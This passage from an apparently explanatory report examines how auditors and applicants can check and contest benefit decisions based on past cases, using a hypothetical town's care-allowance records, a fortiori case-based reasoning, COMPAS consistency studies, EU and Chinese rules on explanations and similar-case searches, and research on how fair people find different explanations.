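This looks serious, but with such small groups it could be due to chance. If the ten outcomes had nothing to do with migration background, outsiders would do at least this well about 10 per cent of the time. Larger groups give stronger evidence but include people who are less like R.

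*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) makes these choices explicit. The user sets the number of people in each group, the similarity measure and the level of statistical significance needed to support a claim of discrimination. The method also requires a causal model of how belonging to the group may have affected other facts about a person. For example, if assessors tend to record fewer hours of care for people who speak the language poorly, comparing R with outsiders who have the same recorded hours would hide that disadvantage.

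The similarity measure can also hide discrimination. With the postcode penalty from the earlier example, the most similar outsiders may all live in R's neighbourhood. If the town refused most applicants from there, whatever their background, and only two of these five outsiders received the allowance, the difference would fall to 20 points. This would suggest that the neighbourhood matters more than migration background. But if most people with a migration background live there, they still bear most of the harm. The auditor should therefore start with a measure that includes only facts the law makes relevant, even if the software uses a different one.

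Another choice is whether to compare each applicant with a fixed number of people. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) compares each person's outcome with the average outcome of matched people outside the group. For comparison, it also tests a nearest-neighbour version with k set to 32. A fixed k always produces a result, even when the 32nd person is nothing like the applicant, whereas strict matching may leave some applicants without a match. An auditor should report how many applicants have no match, because people with unusual circumstances may be among those treated worst.

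A result for R alone does not establish a pattern. The auditor has to repeat the test for every refused member of the group and allow for false alarms. At a 5 per cent significance level, testing 400 refused people could flag up to about 20 even if there were no discrimination.

### The consistency score

The consistency score, which fairness researchers often use, compares every person with their nearest neighbours from any group. The same survey gives the formula:

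$$C=1-\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j\in N_k(i)}|y_i-y_j|$$

N is the number of people, and each difference is 1 if two neighbours had different outcomes and 0 if they had the same outcome. A score of 1 means everyone had the same outcome as their neighbours.

A discriminatory authority can still get a perfect score of 1 when each person's outcome is compared with those of their nearest neighbours. In the survey's example, every Black resident is rejected and every white resident is accepted. If each person's nearest neighbours are of the same race, their outcomes all match. Situation testing would do better because it looks for comparable people outside the group. A town that wrongly refused everybody would also score 1, and situation testing would not detect the error either.

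The score can even fall when someone corrects a mistake. With one neighbour per case, only case E in the town's records has a different outcome from its nearest neighbour, so the score is 6/7 (0.86). After the town corrects A to a grant, the outcomes of A, B and D differ from those of their nearest neighbours, and the score drops to 0.57. With five neighbours, it falls slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49. A town trying to raise its score would therefore have a reason not to correct A.

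### The a fortiori test

The town refused D but granted E, whose claim was weaker. Lawyers call the argument against such a result *a fortiori* ("with stronger reason"). If E's claim was good enough, D's must have been too. The philosopher John Horty turned this into a formal theory of how precedents constrain later decisions. In 2022 Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma used the theory to explain the outputs of machine learning models, treating each row of training data as a precedent.

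Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, state the central rule as follows:

$$G\preceq_s F\quad\text{if and only if}\quad G(d)\preceq_s F(d)\ \text{for every factor } d$$

Case F is at least as strong as case G for outcome s if it is at least as strong on every factor. If the town has already decided G with outcome s, it must decide F the same way. Likewise, if the town has refused a claim, it must also refuse any claim that is no stronger on any factor.

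Before the correction of case A, the town's records break this rule three times:

| Stronger claim, refused | Weaker claim, granted | What makes the first claim stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A | E | 50 euros less income, lives alone |
| D | C | One more hour of care, 200 euros less income |
| D | E | Two more hours of care, 100 euros less income, lives alone |

The rule also gives contradictory answers for Q. The town refused A and D, whose claims were at least as strong as Q's, so under the rule it should refuse Q. But it granted the allowance to E, whose claim was weaker than Q's, so it should also grant it to Q.

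Once the town corrects A, all the remaining conflicts involve D, whose claim was stronger than those of A, C and E. Before the correction, the town would have had to change at least two decisions to remove every conflict. Now it would only have to change D, so the auditor should reopen that file first. If D turns out to be a mistaken refusal, the conflict over Q disappears too, and the rule requires a grant.

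The test found a problem with A that the local disagreement score in an earlier section missed. The test could not show whether A or E was wrong, but the appeal ruling did.

The main advantage of the a fortiori test over situation testing and the consistency score is that it requires no distances or weights, so the auditor does not have to decide how many euros equal an hour of care. It does require someone to specify which direction of each factor favours a grant. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken (2024) draw the same contrast in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, on decision support for the Dutch driving licence office. Ordinary case-based systems compare features such as eyesight or epileptic attacks by numerical similarity, whereas in the legal approach it also matters which decision each value favours.

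A weaker test is to check only for cases with identical facts and different outcomes. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) call a case base coherent if it has no such pairs. The town's case base passes because no two rows are identical. In their experiments, models predicted best when identical cases were all given their majority outcome. That may be sensible for prediction, but an auditor should keep the original decisions, because the purpose of the audit is to find disagreements between them.

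Officials' written reasons can make the test stricter. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, explain that Horty also proposed a "reason model", in which the new case has to share only the factors the judge relied on. Suppose the town granted C's application because C needed 15 hours of care, and living alone played no part. The decision would then also cover someone who needs 15 hours, has the same income and shares a home.

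### Scorecards always pass

A simple parametric model has an advantage in this test. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), proves that the outputs of a generalized linear model never conflict with one another. These models include logistic regression and weighted sums like the town's scorecard. The proof takes each factor's direction from the model's own weights, so if living alone adds points, it counts in the applicant's favor. An applicant who is at least as strong as another on every factor can therefore never receive a lower score.

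kNN offers no such guarantee. As an earlier section showed, the town's original software recommends refusing Q, but would recommend a grant if Q shared a household and had 100 euros more.

A scorecard can pass the test and still be wrong. It would pass even if its cut-off were far too high, or if it gave five points for living alone when the law called for ten. If it subtracted points for living alone, an auditor who used the law to decide which way each factor should count would find conflicts, but could spot the mistake faster by reading the scorecard.

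### Published figures

Van Woerkom and colleagues define a case base's consistency as the percentage of its cases that conflict with no other case. In the town's case base, B, F and G have no conflicts, so consistency is three in seven, or 43 per cent. Correcting A leaves it at 43 per cent, even though the town is then only one decision away from full consistency. An auditor should therefore report the individual conflicts as well as the percentage.

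The researchers applied this measure to several datasets. One covers people assessed in Broward County, Florida, by COMPAS, a US program for predicting reoffending.

| Dataset | Cases | What the label records | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5,873 | Whether the person reoffended within two years | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, only age and earlier offences, relabelled | 907 | The prediction of a simple rule | 100% |
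| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | Whether the law requires compensation | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | Whether the rules grant the benefit | 48.5% or 71.1% |

The label records whether people later reoffended, so the figure of 8.1 per cent does not mean that officials in Florida were inconsistent. One person's reoffending does not set a precedent for others. When the researchers replaced these outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule, every conflict disappeared.

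A few unusual cases were enough to make the figure very low. The case of a 49-year-old woman who reoffended despite having no earlier offences conflicted with those of 2,296 people who did not reoffend. The case of a 23-year-old man who did not reoffend despite having 11 earlier offences conflicted with those of 1,765 people who did. Together these two account for about three-quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent cases. In a case base of official decisions, a single clerical error could have a similar effect, so the auditor should start with the cases that have the most conflicts.

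The welfare data contain no mistakes, because a computer applied the rules. Their consistency is still low because distance to the hospital has no fixed direction. It must be short if the applicant's spouse is an in-patient and long if the spouse is an out-patient. The two percentages come from two statistical methods for estimating each factor's direction, which gave different directions for distance. When the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusted the rules to match, consistency rose to 100 per cent.

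The theory assumes that each factor favours the same outcome whatever the other factors are. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together might be a reason to go. Before running the test, a town should ask its lawyers whether any of its own factors could favour a different outcome when combined.

High percentages can also mislead, because the test can compare two cases only if one is at least as strong as the other on every factor. If the factors were unrelated and had no ties, 25 per cent of pairs would be comparable with three factors, but only 0.2 per cent with ten. A case base with many factors may therefore look consistent simply because few of its cases are comparable. In the town, six of the 21 pairs are comparable, and three of those conflict.

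None of these figures measures how consistently officials decided real applications. The legal datasets contain the results of applying rules, and the COMPAS labels record later behaviour. The figures show when the test works, but they don't give a public authority a normal level to compare its own figures with.

### Discretion and unrecorded facts

An authority accused of inconsistency may answer that its officials knew facts that are missing from the case base. For example, an applicant who was refused help may already have received equivalent help from an insurer. The law may also have given the officials discretion.

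Another study of COMPAS strongly supports the objection about missing facts. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested the program's risk scores instead of people's later behaviour. The scores were between 0 and 14 per cent consistent, depending on the type of score and how the researchers set the directions. Yet the developers say that the scores come largely from regression models, which should produce no conflicts. The researchers think the most likely reason for the conflicts is that the published data lack some of the program's inputs, such as a measure of drug problems. Two people's scores can then seem to conflict because the data omit a fact on which the two differed.

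A conflict is therefore a reason to read both files, but it does not prove that either decision was wrong. If D's file mentions the insurer, the town can record such help for every case and run the test again. The conflict will disappear if the difference was relevant. If the file contains no such difference, the town can ask the official who decided D to explain the decision, but an explanation first given years later deserves less weight than one written at the time.

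The auditor can settle some conflicts by comparing the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the bodies that made them. In common law systems, the more recent decision of the higher court normally prevails. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) builds this principle into a formal model. It excludes decisions that a court with the power to do so has overruled, much as the appeal body overruled A, and decisions made in ignorance of a binding precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), by the same researchers, adds that a decision from the same day or week may have come too late for the other court to consider. The town's officials do not bind one another as courts do, but the auditor can still use dates and appeal rulings to set aside conflicts that have an obvious explanation.

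Discretion is a weaker defence, because an official who may refuse D or grant E still needs a reason to refuse the stronger claim while granting the weaker one. The auditor can also check whether the unexplained conflicts mainly disadvantage one group. Suppose there are 1,000 comparable pairs in which the person with the stronger claim has a migration background and the person with the weaker claim does not, and the town refused the stronger claim and granted the weaker in 80 of them. If this happened in only 20 of 1,000 pairs with the roles reversed, individual discretion would not be enough to explain the difference. Unrecorded facts that differed between the groups might explain it, so the auditor would have to read a sample of files from both sets.

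Investigating conflicts can also reveal unsuspected problems. COMPAS recommends a level of supervision based mainly on its risk scores, which are included in the published data. In the analysis of the COMPAS dataset, these recommendations were 84 per cent consistent when the researchers used the raw scores, and 100 per cent consistent when they used the grades from 1 to 10 that COMPAS derives from them. This increase should have been impossible, because grouping scores into grades can create conflicts but cannot remove them. The researchers found that one defendant with a raw score of 0.14 had received a grade of 7, while another with a raw score of 0.11 had received an 8.

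They first described this as an error in the dataset. Van Woerkom's thesis later traced the conflicts to the use of several reference groups for converting scores into grades, some of them apparently made up almost entirely of men. This created a problem for other research, because many studies had compared defendants' grades as if they were all on the same scale.

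## Contesting a decision that rests on past cases

Unlike an auditor, who looks for patterns across many files, applicant Q has only one refusal to work from and perhaps a few weeks to appeal. Suppose the town's letter lists cases A to E with their recorded facts and outcomes, and nobody has yet noticed the appeal ruling in A's file. Q could use the list to challenge the refusal on several grounds. Some are much stronger than others, and one can help the town.

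### Five grounds of challenge

HYPO, the program that generated arguments about trade secrets, cited similar cases, pointed out differences and offered counterexamples in reply. Q can do all three. CATO, a successor that Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students, added arguments about how much a difference matters. One side could emphasise a difference by connecting it to a broader legal issue, and the other could downplay it by pointing to another fact relevant to the same issue.

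The obvious reply to a list of refusals, that Q's facts are different, hurts Q when used against case A. The only recorded difference is that A had 50 euros less income, which made A's claim stronger, so the town can answer that it had even more reason to refuse Q. Case D is worse for Q, because that applicant also needed two more hours of care.

The argument works only against case B, whose applicant needed 12 hours of help a week, compared with Q's 14. Q could emphasise the difference by explaining that the extra two hours cover help with getting to bed, without which Q could not stay at home. The town could downplay the difference if the applicant in case B also needed someone in the house at night. Q would have to see the file for case B to check that reply.

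If the appeal body agrees that B is not comparable, it should have the software search again. Case F then takes B's place and the vote changes to 3–2 for a grant. If the appeal body merely crossed B off the list, the vote would be a tie.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, propose a more systematic way of dealing with differences, borrowed from property valuation. A valuer who compares two houses adjusts the known price for, say, an extra bedroom. For case B, one would ask whether the town would still have refused someone who needed two more hours of care. Answering this requires an agreed value for an hour of care. Valuers can estimate such values from sale prices, but the town's records contain only grants and refusals.

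Q's best argument about case A is that the town decided it wrongly. The appeal body has already ruled that it did, and correcting the record changes the recommendation for Q to a grant. But Q will not learn about the ruling unless the letter gives each case's appeal status. If the applicant in case A had never appealed, Q would have to show that the town misjudged a stranger's needs, probably without the file or the stranger's help. An appeal body might reasonably decline to re-examine case A as part of Q's appeal.

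Q can argue from case E using only the list and the rule that living alone favours a grant. E needed the same care as Q and had the same income, but received the allowance despite sharing a home. Under the a fortiori test, Q, who lives alone, should receive it too. The software ranks E only fifth because its similarity measure counts the difference in household regardless of whom it favours.

The town would reply with case D, a stronger claim that it refused. If the records are left uncorrected, neither side clearly wins. The appeal ruling on A would settle the matter in Q's favour, because the refusal of D would then be the only inconsistent decision.

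A fourth ground is that the similarity measure ignores a relevant fact. For example, Q may need help at night, but the form records only weekly hours. The town must consider any fact that the law makes relevant, whatever software it uses, so Q could raise this without seeing any neighbours. The list makes the omission easier to notice, because it gives the same three facts for every case, but it does not show whether adding night care would change the neighbours. An appeal body that can remake the decision does not need to know this, because it can consider Q's need for night care directly.

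Q could also object to how the measure uses the facts it does have. But the list does not show the software's worst fault, which is that it recommends refusing everyone who lives alone.

The last ground is that the rules have changed. If the town refused B and D before a reform made the allowance more generous, Q can argue that those refusals no longer count. The town cannot dismiss older grants in the same way, because anyone who qualified under the stricter rules would normally qualify now. This asymmetry is legitimate when past cases are used as arguments. If the recommendation comes from a vote among past cases, however, dropping only the old refusals would tilt the case base towards grants, so the town should decide those cases again under the new rules.

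| Ground | What Q needs to know | Recommendation if Q is right |
|---|---|---|
| My facts differ from B's | Recorded facts, and B's file if the town disputes the difference | Grant, 3–2, with F in place of B |
| The town decided A wrongly | The appeal ruling | Grant, 3–2 |
| E is a better comparison | Which household favours a grant | Still refusal, 3–2, but the argument does not depend on the vote |
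| The measure ignores a relevant fact | What the law makes relevant | Unknown until the town adds the fact and searches again |
| The rules changed after B and D | The dates and the old rules | Grant, 3–2, with F and G in their place |

### Unlawful favours

The town can also answer the comparison with E by arguing that it should never have given E the allowance. Equal treatment does not oblige an authority to repeat an unlawful favour, a principle German lawyers call "no equality in wrongdoing". In *Rank Group* (2011), a dispute about value added tax on gambling, the EU's Court of Justice held that nobody may rely on an unlawful act committed in favour of someone else.

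The principle is sensible, since one official's mistake would otherwise bind the town for ever. But the town should have to show that the grant to E was unlawful, not merely that the software flags it as unusual. Likewise, if the town acted unlawfully in refusing D the allowance, that refusal is no reason to refuse Q.

If the grant to E was lawful, Q has a stronger case but could still lose. German courts can use the constitutional guarantee of equality to hold an authority to its own lawful practice. But a single grant is weak evidence of a practice, particularly where the law leaves officials discretion. Both Q and a careful appeal body would want to find more cases like E's.

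### What Q could argue against other explanations

A score alone helps Q much less. If the letter said only that Q scored 32 and that the town refused the application, Q could correct a wrong income but would not know whether the correction would change the decision.

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a similar difficulty faced by teachers in Houston. The school district used a statistical score to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts, while the company that produced the score kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations. The case is a strong argument against secret scores, but it provides little evidence about whether examples or the formula would have helped the teachers more.

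The published scorecard described earlier would let Q check everything. Q is one point below the cut-off and each weekly hour of care is worth three points, so Q could see that one more hour would put them above it and might ask for a new assessment.

The scorecard is less helpful if Q thinks its weights are wrong. Three points for an hour may be too few, but Q needs something to compare that weight with, and past cases can provide it. Applicant E would score only 27, five points fewer than Q, yet the town gave E the allowance. Q could use that decision as evidence that the scorecard undervalues care or overvalues living alone, although the town could reply that the grant was a mistake.

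A counterfactual statement, such as "with an income of 1,400 euros, Q would have received the allowance", is shorter, but it assumes that everything else in the scorecard is right. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe a relevant distinction between recourse and appeal. Recourse means accepting the first decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different result. Appealing means claiming that the decision was wrong, for instance because the data were faulty or incomplete.

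Advising Q to earn 100 euros less is poor recourse, but if the town had mistakenly counted a 100-euro housing payment as income, the same advice would show Q that the mistake was decisive. A counterfactual can also expose a faulty system. If the town's kNN software generated advice that Q should share a household and earn more, an appeal body could see that something was wrong without statistical training.

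Past cases are therefore the best of these explanations for showing unequal treatment, while the scorecard is better for finding a decisive error in Q's own facts. The town could provide both, but it would have to say which one produced the recommendation. Otherwise, Q might use the appeal to dispute cases that had no effect on the recommendation.

### The missing legal reason

Q cannot learn from any of the five cases why the law permits a refusal. Suppose an official thinks Q can pay for 14 hours of care out of 1,500 euros a month. Q could respond by showing what care costs. But the list doesn't show that affordability was the issue, so Q might spend the whole appeal arguing about B's hours.

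Many legal systems require authorities to give reasons that a list of similar past cases does not provide. In Australia, an affected person with the right to appeal can request a statement of reasons. According to *Designing for Contestation*, this statement should contain the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires written decisions to state the main factual and legal grounds. Where officials have discretion, the reasons should also show the considerations that guided them.

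The German rule exempts decisions that an authority issues with automatic equipment, if the circumstances do not call for reasons. Applying that exemption to Q's refusal would be hard to defend, because the refusal depends on weighing several facts. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also includes a duty to give reasons, but its wording addresses the EU's own institutions and agencies, so Q would normally rely on national law.

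In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tested whether software could check the legal reasons in benefit notices from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. When a county decides a case, it must send a notice explaining the legal basis.

The researchers used a language model to turn the CalFresh regulations into formal rules. They used 50 published appeal decisions to reconstruct what each county had told the applicant, what it had decided and what the applicant said about the facts. A logic program then checked whether the county's explanation was compatible with the rules and, if not, identified the conflicting provisions. A conflict means that the explanation fails to justify the decision, though the decision may still be correct for another reason.

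Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the program found legal violations in explanations that seemed reasonable or complete to human readers. The researchers chose contested decisions to cover five eligibility questions, so the results cannot show how often ordinary notices are deficient. The method also suits rules with definite conditions, such as an income limit, better than it suits decisions like the town's, which weigh facts without a threshold.

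The town could make the neighbours more useful by storing the legal reason for each old decision. If it refused A because care was affordable, and B because B needed too little care, Q would know that the two refusals support different arguments. The town would still need to give Q a separate reason in the letter, because an official who copied the reason from A could miss that Q's care costs twice as much.

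### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to contest decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. As *Conceptualising Contestability* explains, that paragraph concerns decisions that rest on consent or are necessary for a contract. An automated decision about a care allowance would usually fall under a different exception, for decisions that legislation authorises. The legislation must then provide its own suitable safeguards.

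An official made the decision in Q's case, which complicates it further. The decision does not rest solely on automation if officials actually examine each file, but Q has a good argument that it does if they approve whatever the software recommends. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. This could plausibly apply to a recommendation within one public office, but the facts are different.

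In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might help to say how different personal data would have changed the result.

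The words "actually applied" are a strong argument for faithful explanations. Post-hoc examples alone would not satisfy that wording, because they played no part in the result. The neighbours in a kNN vote did, but just listing them would probably not be enough either. Q would need to know, in plain language, that the software compared three facts, how much each counted, and that the majority among five cases determined the recommendation. A counterfactual would also be useful.

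Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers officials' decisions more directly. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the body using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

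Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed too. The article is outside the chapter that contains those duties, which suggests the original date still stands. But that chapter also contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and without them it is uncertain which systems Article 86 covers. A town that already gives proper reasons would lose little by explaining the software's role now.

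### China's rules on similar-case searches

China has gone further than most countries in turning the search for similar cases into a procedure. Its rules apply to courts and not to benefit offices, but they deal with problems that the town would also face. The Supreme People's Court issued them in July 2020 to make decisions more consistent. The Library of Congress' *China* (2020) gives the main provisions:

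- **When to search.** Judges must search if someone proposes referring the case to a judges' meeting or the court's adjudication committee, if the legal principles are unclear or not yet uniform, or if a senior judge requires it. There is also a category for other relevant circumstances.
- **Where to search.** Judges start with Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and edits. Next come its model cases and judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next court up and the judge's own court. Once they find a similar case at one level, they need not search the levels below. Except for Guiding Cases, they give preference to the last three years.
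- **What the cases do.** Courts should refer to a similar Guiding Case unless it conflicts with later law. They may consider the others.
- **How to answer the parties.** If a party cites a Guiding Case, the judgment must say whether the court referred to it and why. For other past cases, the court can respond in different ways, such as by giving an explanation.
- **What to do about conflicts.** If similar cases apply the law inconsistently, the matter goes to a separate mechanism for resolving differences.

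The town could learn most from the ranking. kNN gives a ruling by the appeal body no more weight than any other decision. A search that began with appeal rulings would have found A's grant first and might have stopped there. The conflict mechanism would suit cases D and E. A panel could decide which of them to correct, but Q's appeal should not have to wait for that decision.

The duty to answer is also promising, because an applicant who cites E should at least learn why the town thinks E is different. But Chinese courts often ignore this duty. For *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, Xu (2025) analysed 10,105 judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, that mentioned guiding cases or similar-case searches. Many litigants had used the term "Guiding Case" for something else. After removing irrelevant judgments and combining related ones, Xu had 806 disputes about Guiding Cases and 2,883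 about similar-case searches.

The courts failed to respond to a cited Guiding Case in 65 per cent of the disputes in the first group. That group includes disputes in which the court itself brought up a Guiding Case, and the rate was higher when litigants cited one. Litigants cited a Guiding Case in 622 disputes. By Xu's counts, the courts gave no answer in 524 of these (84 per cent) and followed the cited case in 24. When courts did respond, they could reject the cited case in one sentence by saying that its facts were different.

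In the second group, courts appeared to ignore similar cases or requests for a search in 85 per cent of disputes. Xu finds this unsurprising because no directive requires an explicit answer about ordinary similar cases. Under the 2020 rules, courts should respond to them but can do so in various ways. A judge might explain the point at a hearing and leave it out of the judgment, so its absence there does not prove that the judge ignored the case.

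The findings also call for caution because the public database contained at most about 70 per cent of judgments in some years and regions, and the study covers only the first 17 months of the national search rules. The evidence is still good enough to show that a written duty to answer does not ensure that an answer is given.

Appeal courts offer a partial remedy. Xu found no judgment that expressly overturned a decision because the lower court had failed to follow a Guiding Case, but in a couple of disputes an appeal court ordered a new trial because the lower court had not responded to one. Appeal courts also sent some cases back because nobody had searched for similar cases. Checking whether an authority responded to a past case is easier than checking whether its comparison was right, so the town's appeal body could enforce a duty to respond even if it deferred to officials on the content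 of the response.

### Whether people think such explanations are fair

An applicant who finds an explanation unfair may be more inclined to contest the decision. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how people reacted to invented automated decisions that went against the person concerned, in matters such as loans, car insurance and promotion at work.

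The researchers compared four kinds of explanation. The first showed how much each fact had influenced the decision, and the second showed how much a fact would have to change to alter the result. The third described one similar past case, and the fourth gave statistics about people of the same age, gender or other group.

After interviewing 19 people, Binns and colleagues ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each judged 12 decisions and saw either one kind of explanation throughout or none. The kind of explanation generally made no significant difference to their judgments. In the second, 65 people saw the same applicant rejected by four lenders or insurers, each with a different explanation. They rated the explanation based on a similar case lower than the one based on changing a fact, on both the fairness of the process and the appropriateness of the factors. For loans,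 they also thought the outcome was less deserved when it was explained by a similar case.

Q will normally receive one letter from one town, so the first experiment is closer to Q's situation. The second suggests what might happen if a reform replaced another kind of explanation and people could compare the two.

The objections in the interviews are more informative than the ratings. One participant pointed out that a similar person's bad performance might have had other causes. This objection is strong when an insurer raises someone's premium because a similar driver later had an accident, since the insurer is predicting one person's behaviour from another's. It is weaker when the town cites A to show how it treated someone in Q's position, because the town is then making a claim about its own consistency. The experiments tested only the predictive use of similar cases.

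Dodge et al. (2019) used a real model, a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending. They asked 160 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of its predictions, which were shown with the same four kinds of explanation. The case-based explanation gave the number of people in the training data with identical recorded facts and the share of them who had reoffended. People rated it less fair than the others, but the differences were only marginally significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08).

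Some participants thought there were too few identical people, or too small a majority among them, to justify the prediction. One objected to a comparison with only 22 people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. In 16 per cent of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome, so the cases contradicted the prediction.

Dodge (2022), one of those researchers, argues in *Position* that designers should not explain a prediction by cases unless the model is kNN or something similar. Leake (2022) replies that the evidence about people's preferences comes largely from studies of fairness judgements, and that other experiments have supported explanation by cases. That is a fair point about the technique in general, but it does not help the town much, because Q would be judging fairness.

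Su and colleagues object that none of the case-based systems in these studies gave faithful explanations, and this answers part of the criticism. The contradictions arose because the regression, rather than the cases, produced the prediction. If kNN makes the recommendation by a plain vote and the letter shows every neighbour, the majority of those neighbours must agree with the recommendation.

The objection does not answer the complaint about small numbers. Anyone who thinks 22 people are too few is unlikely to be satisfied with five, and Q's list is split 3–2. Making the explanation faithful could make the refusal look less fair, because Q would see how little supported it, but that would help Q. A low fairness rating counts against an explanation only if the decision was fair, and neither experiment measured whether people could tell good decisions from bad ones or win an appeal.

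### Other people's files

To contest a comparison with A, Q needs information about A, who never agreed to help with Q's appeal. Details about someone's care are health data, which the GDPR specially protects. Dodge warns that even without a name, a combination of facts such as gender, birth date and location can identify a person indirectly. In a small town, Q might recognise a neighbour from the hours of care, the income and the date of the refusal.

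The town could hide exact figures, but that can remove the fact that makes a comparison fair or unfair. Suppose it reports hours in bands of 10 to 14 and 15 to 19, and income in bands of 500 euros. Q and B then look identical because both live alone, need 10 to 14 hours and have 1,500 to 1,999 euros. The bands hide the two-hour difference, which is Q's only recorded argument against B. They also put applicant A in a lower income band than Q, although their incomes differ by just 50 euros.

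The missing details are often the most sensitive ones. If A's daughter next door had provided the care, the town could not explain how A's case differed from Q's without revealing something about A's family. Su and colleagues accept that explaining by example is impossible if the training data are private. A public authority need not choose between showing Q the files and giving up on examples, because someone else can read the files.

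*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* points to a solution when the body holding the data thinks an explanation would reveal other people's protected data or trade secrets. The body must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

The town's appeal body could do something similar by reading A's full file and giving Q a summary of any relevant difference. For instance, it could say that A already had enough unpaid help, without mentioning a daughter. Q would have to trust the summary, so it would also help to let an independent adviser see the file but not copy it. The town could also ask past applicants for permission to show more of the cases it expects to cite often.

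### When only the authority can search

Even with generous access to five files, Q depends on the town's choice of cases. If the letter had enclosed only A and B, Q would not have known about E. The town can look for past cases that support its refusal, try different weights and enclose the most favourable list, while Q can respond only to the cases enclosed. In HYPO, by contrast, both sides drew their arguments from the same case base.

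Chinese litigants can search published judgments themselves, but they cannot see the report of the court's own search. Yuan's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* describes how these reports are made, drawing on internships at three courts. An intern often does the search, a judge's assistant checks it, and the results go into an auxiliary file closed to the parties. The reports usually reproduce the reasoning of past cases without analysing whether it applies to the current one.

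Yuan also found that parties rarely cited useful cases, and thought few lawyers knew how to. Publishing decisions would therefore not be enough for Q, who may have no lawyer. The town could let a free advice service search the case base for applicants. To find more cases like E, the adviser would search for every grant to someone whose claim was no stronger than Q's, which would be more useful for an appeal than searching for the nearest cases.

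Unlimited searches would create a privacy risk, because someone could change the hours or income slightly with each search until the results revealed a particular person's exact figures. The service could limit the number of searches and show full details only for cases it intends to cite. The town should also give the appeal body a log of its own searches, including those whose results it left out of the letter.

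*Designing for Contestation* explains that good practice in Australia is to warn people before an unfavourable decision and let them respond. If the town sent Q the neighbours at that stage, Q could mention E before an official had a refusal to defend. A review after the decision needs a person who will look beyond the software, because the same search on the same case base would produce the same refusal.

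Authorities can also use their search tools to investigate applicants. Xu describes Chinese courts that look up how many compensation claims a consumer has made to decide whether they are a genuine consumer or make a business of buying defective goods and suing. One woman complained on appeal that this invaded her privacy, and the court replied that the lower court's judges had simply done their job. If the town searched for Q's earlier applications, it should tell Q what it found and give Q time to reply.
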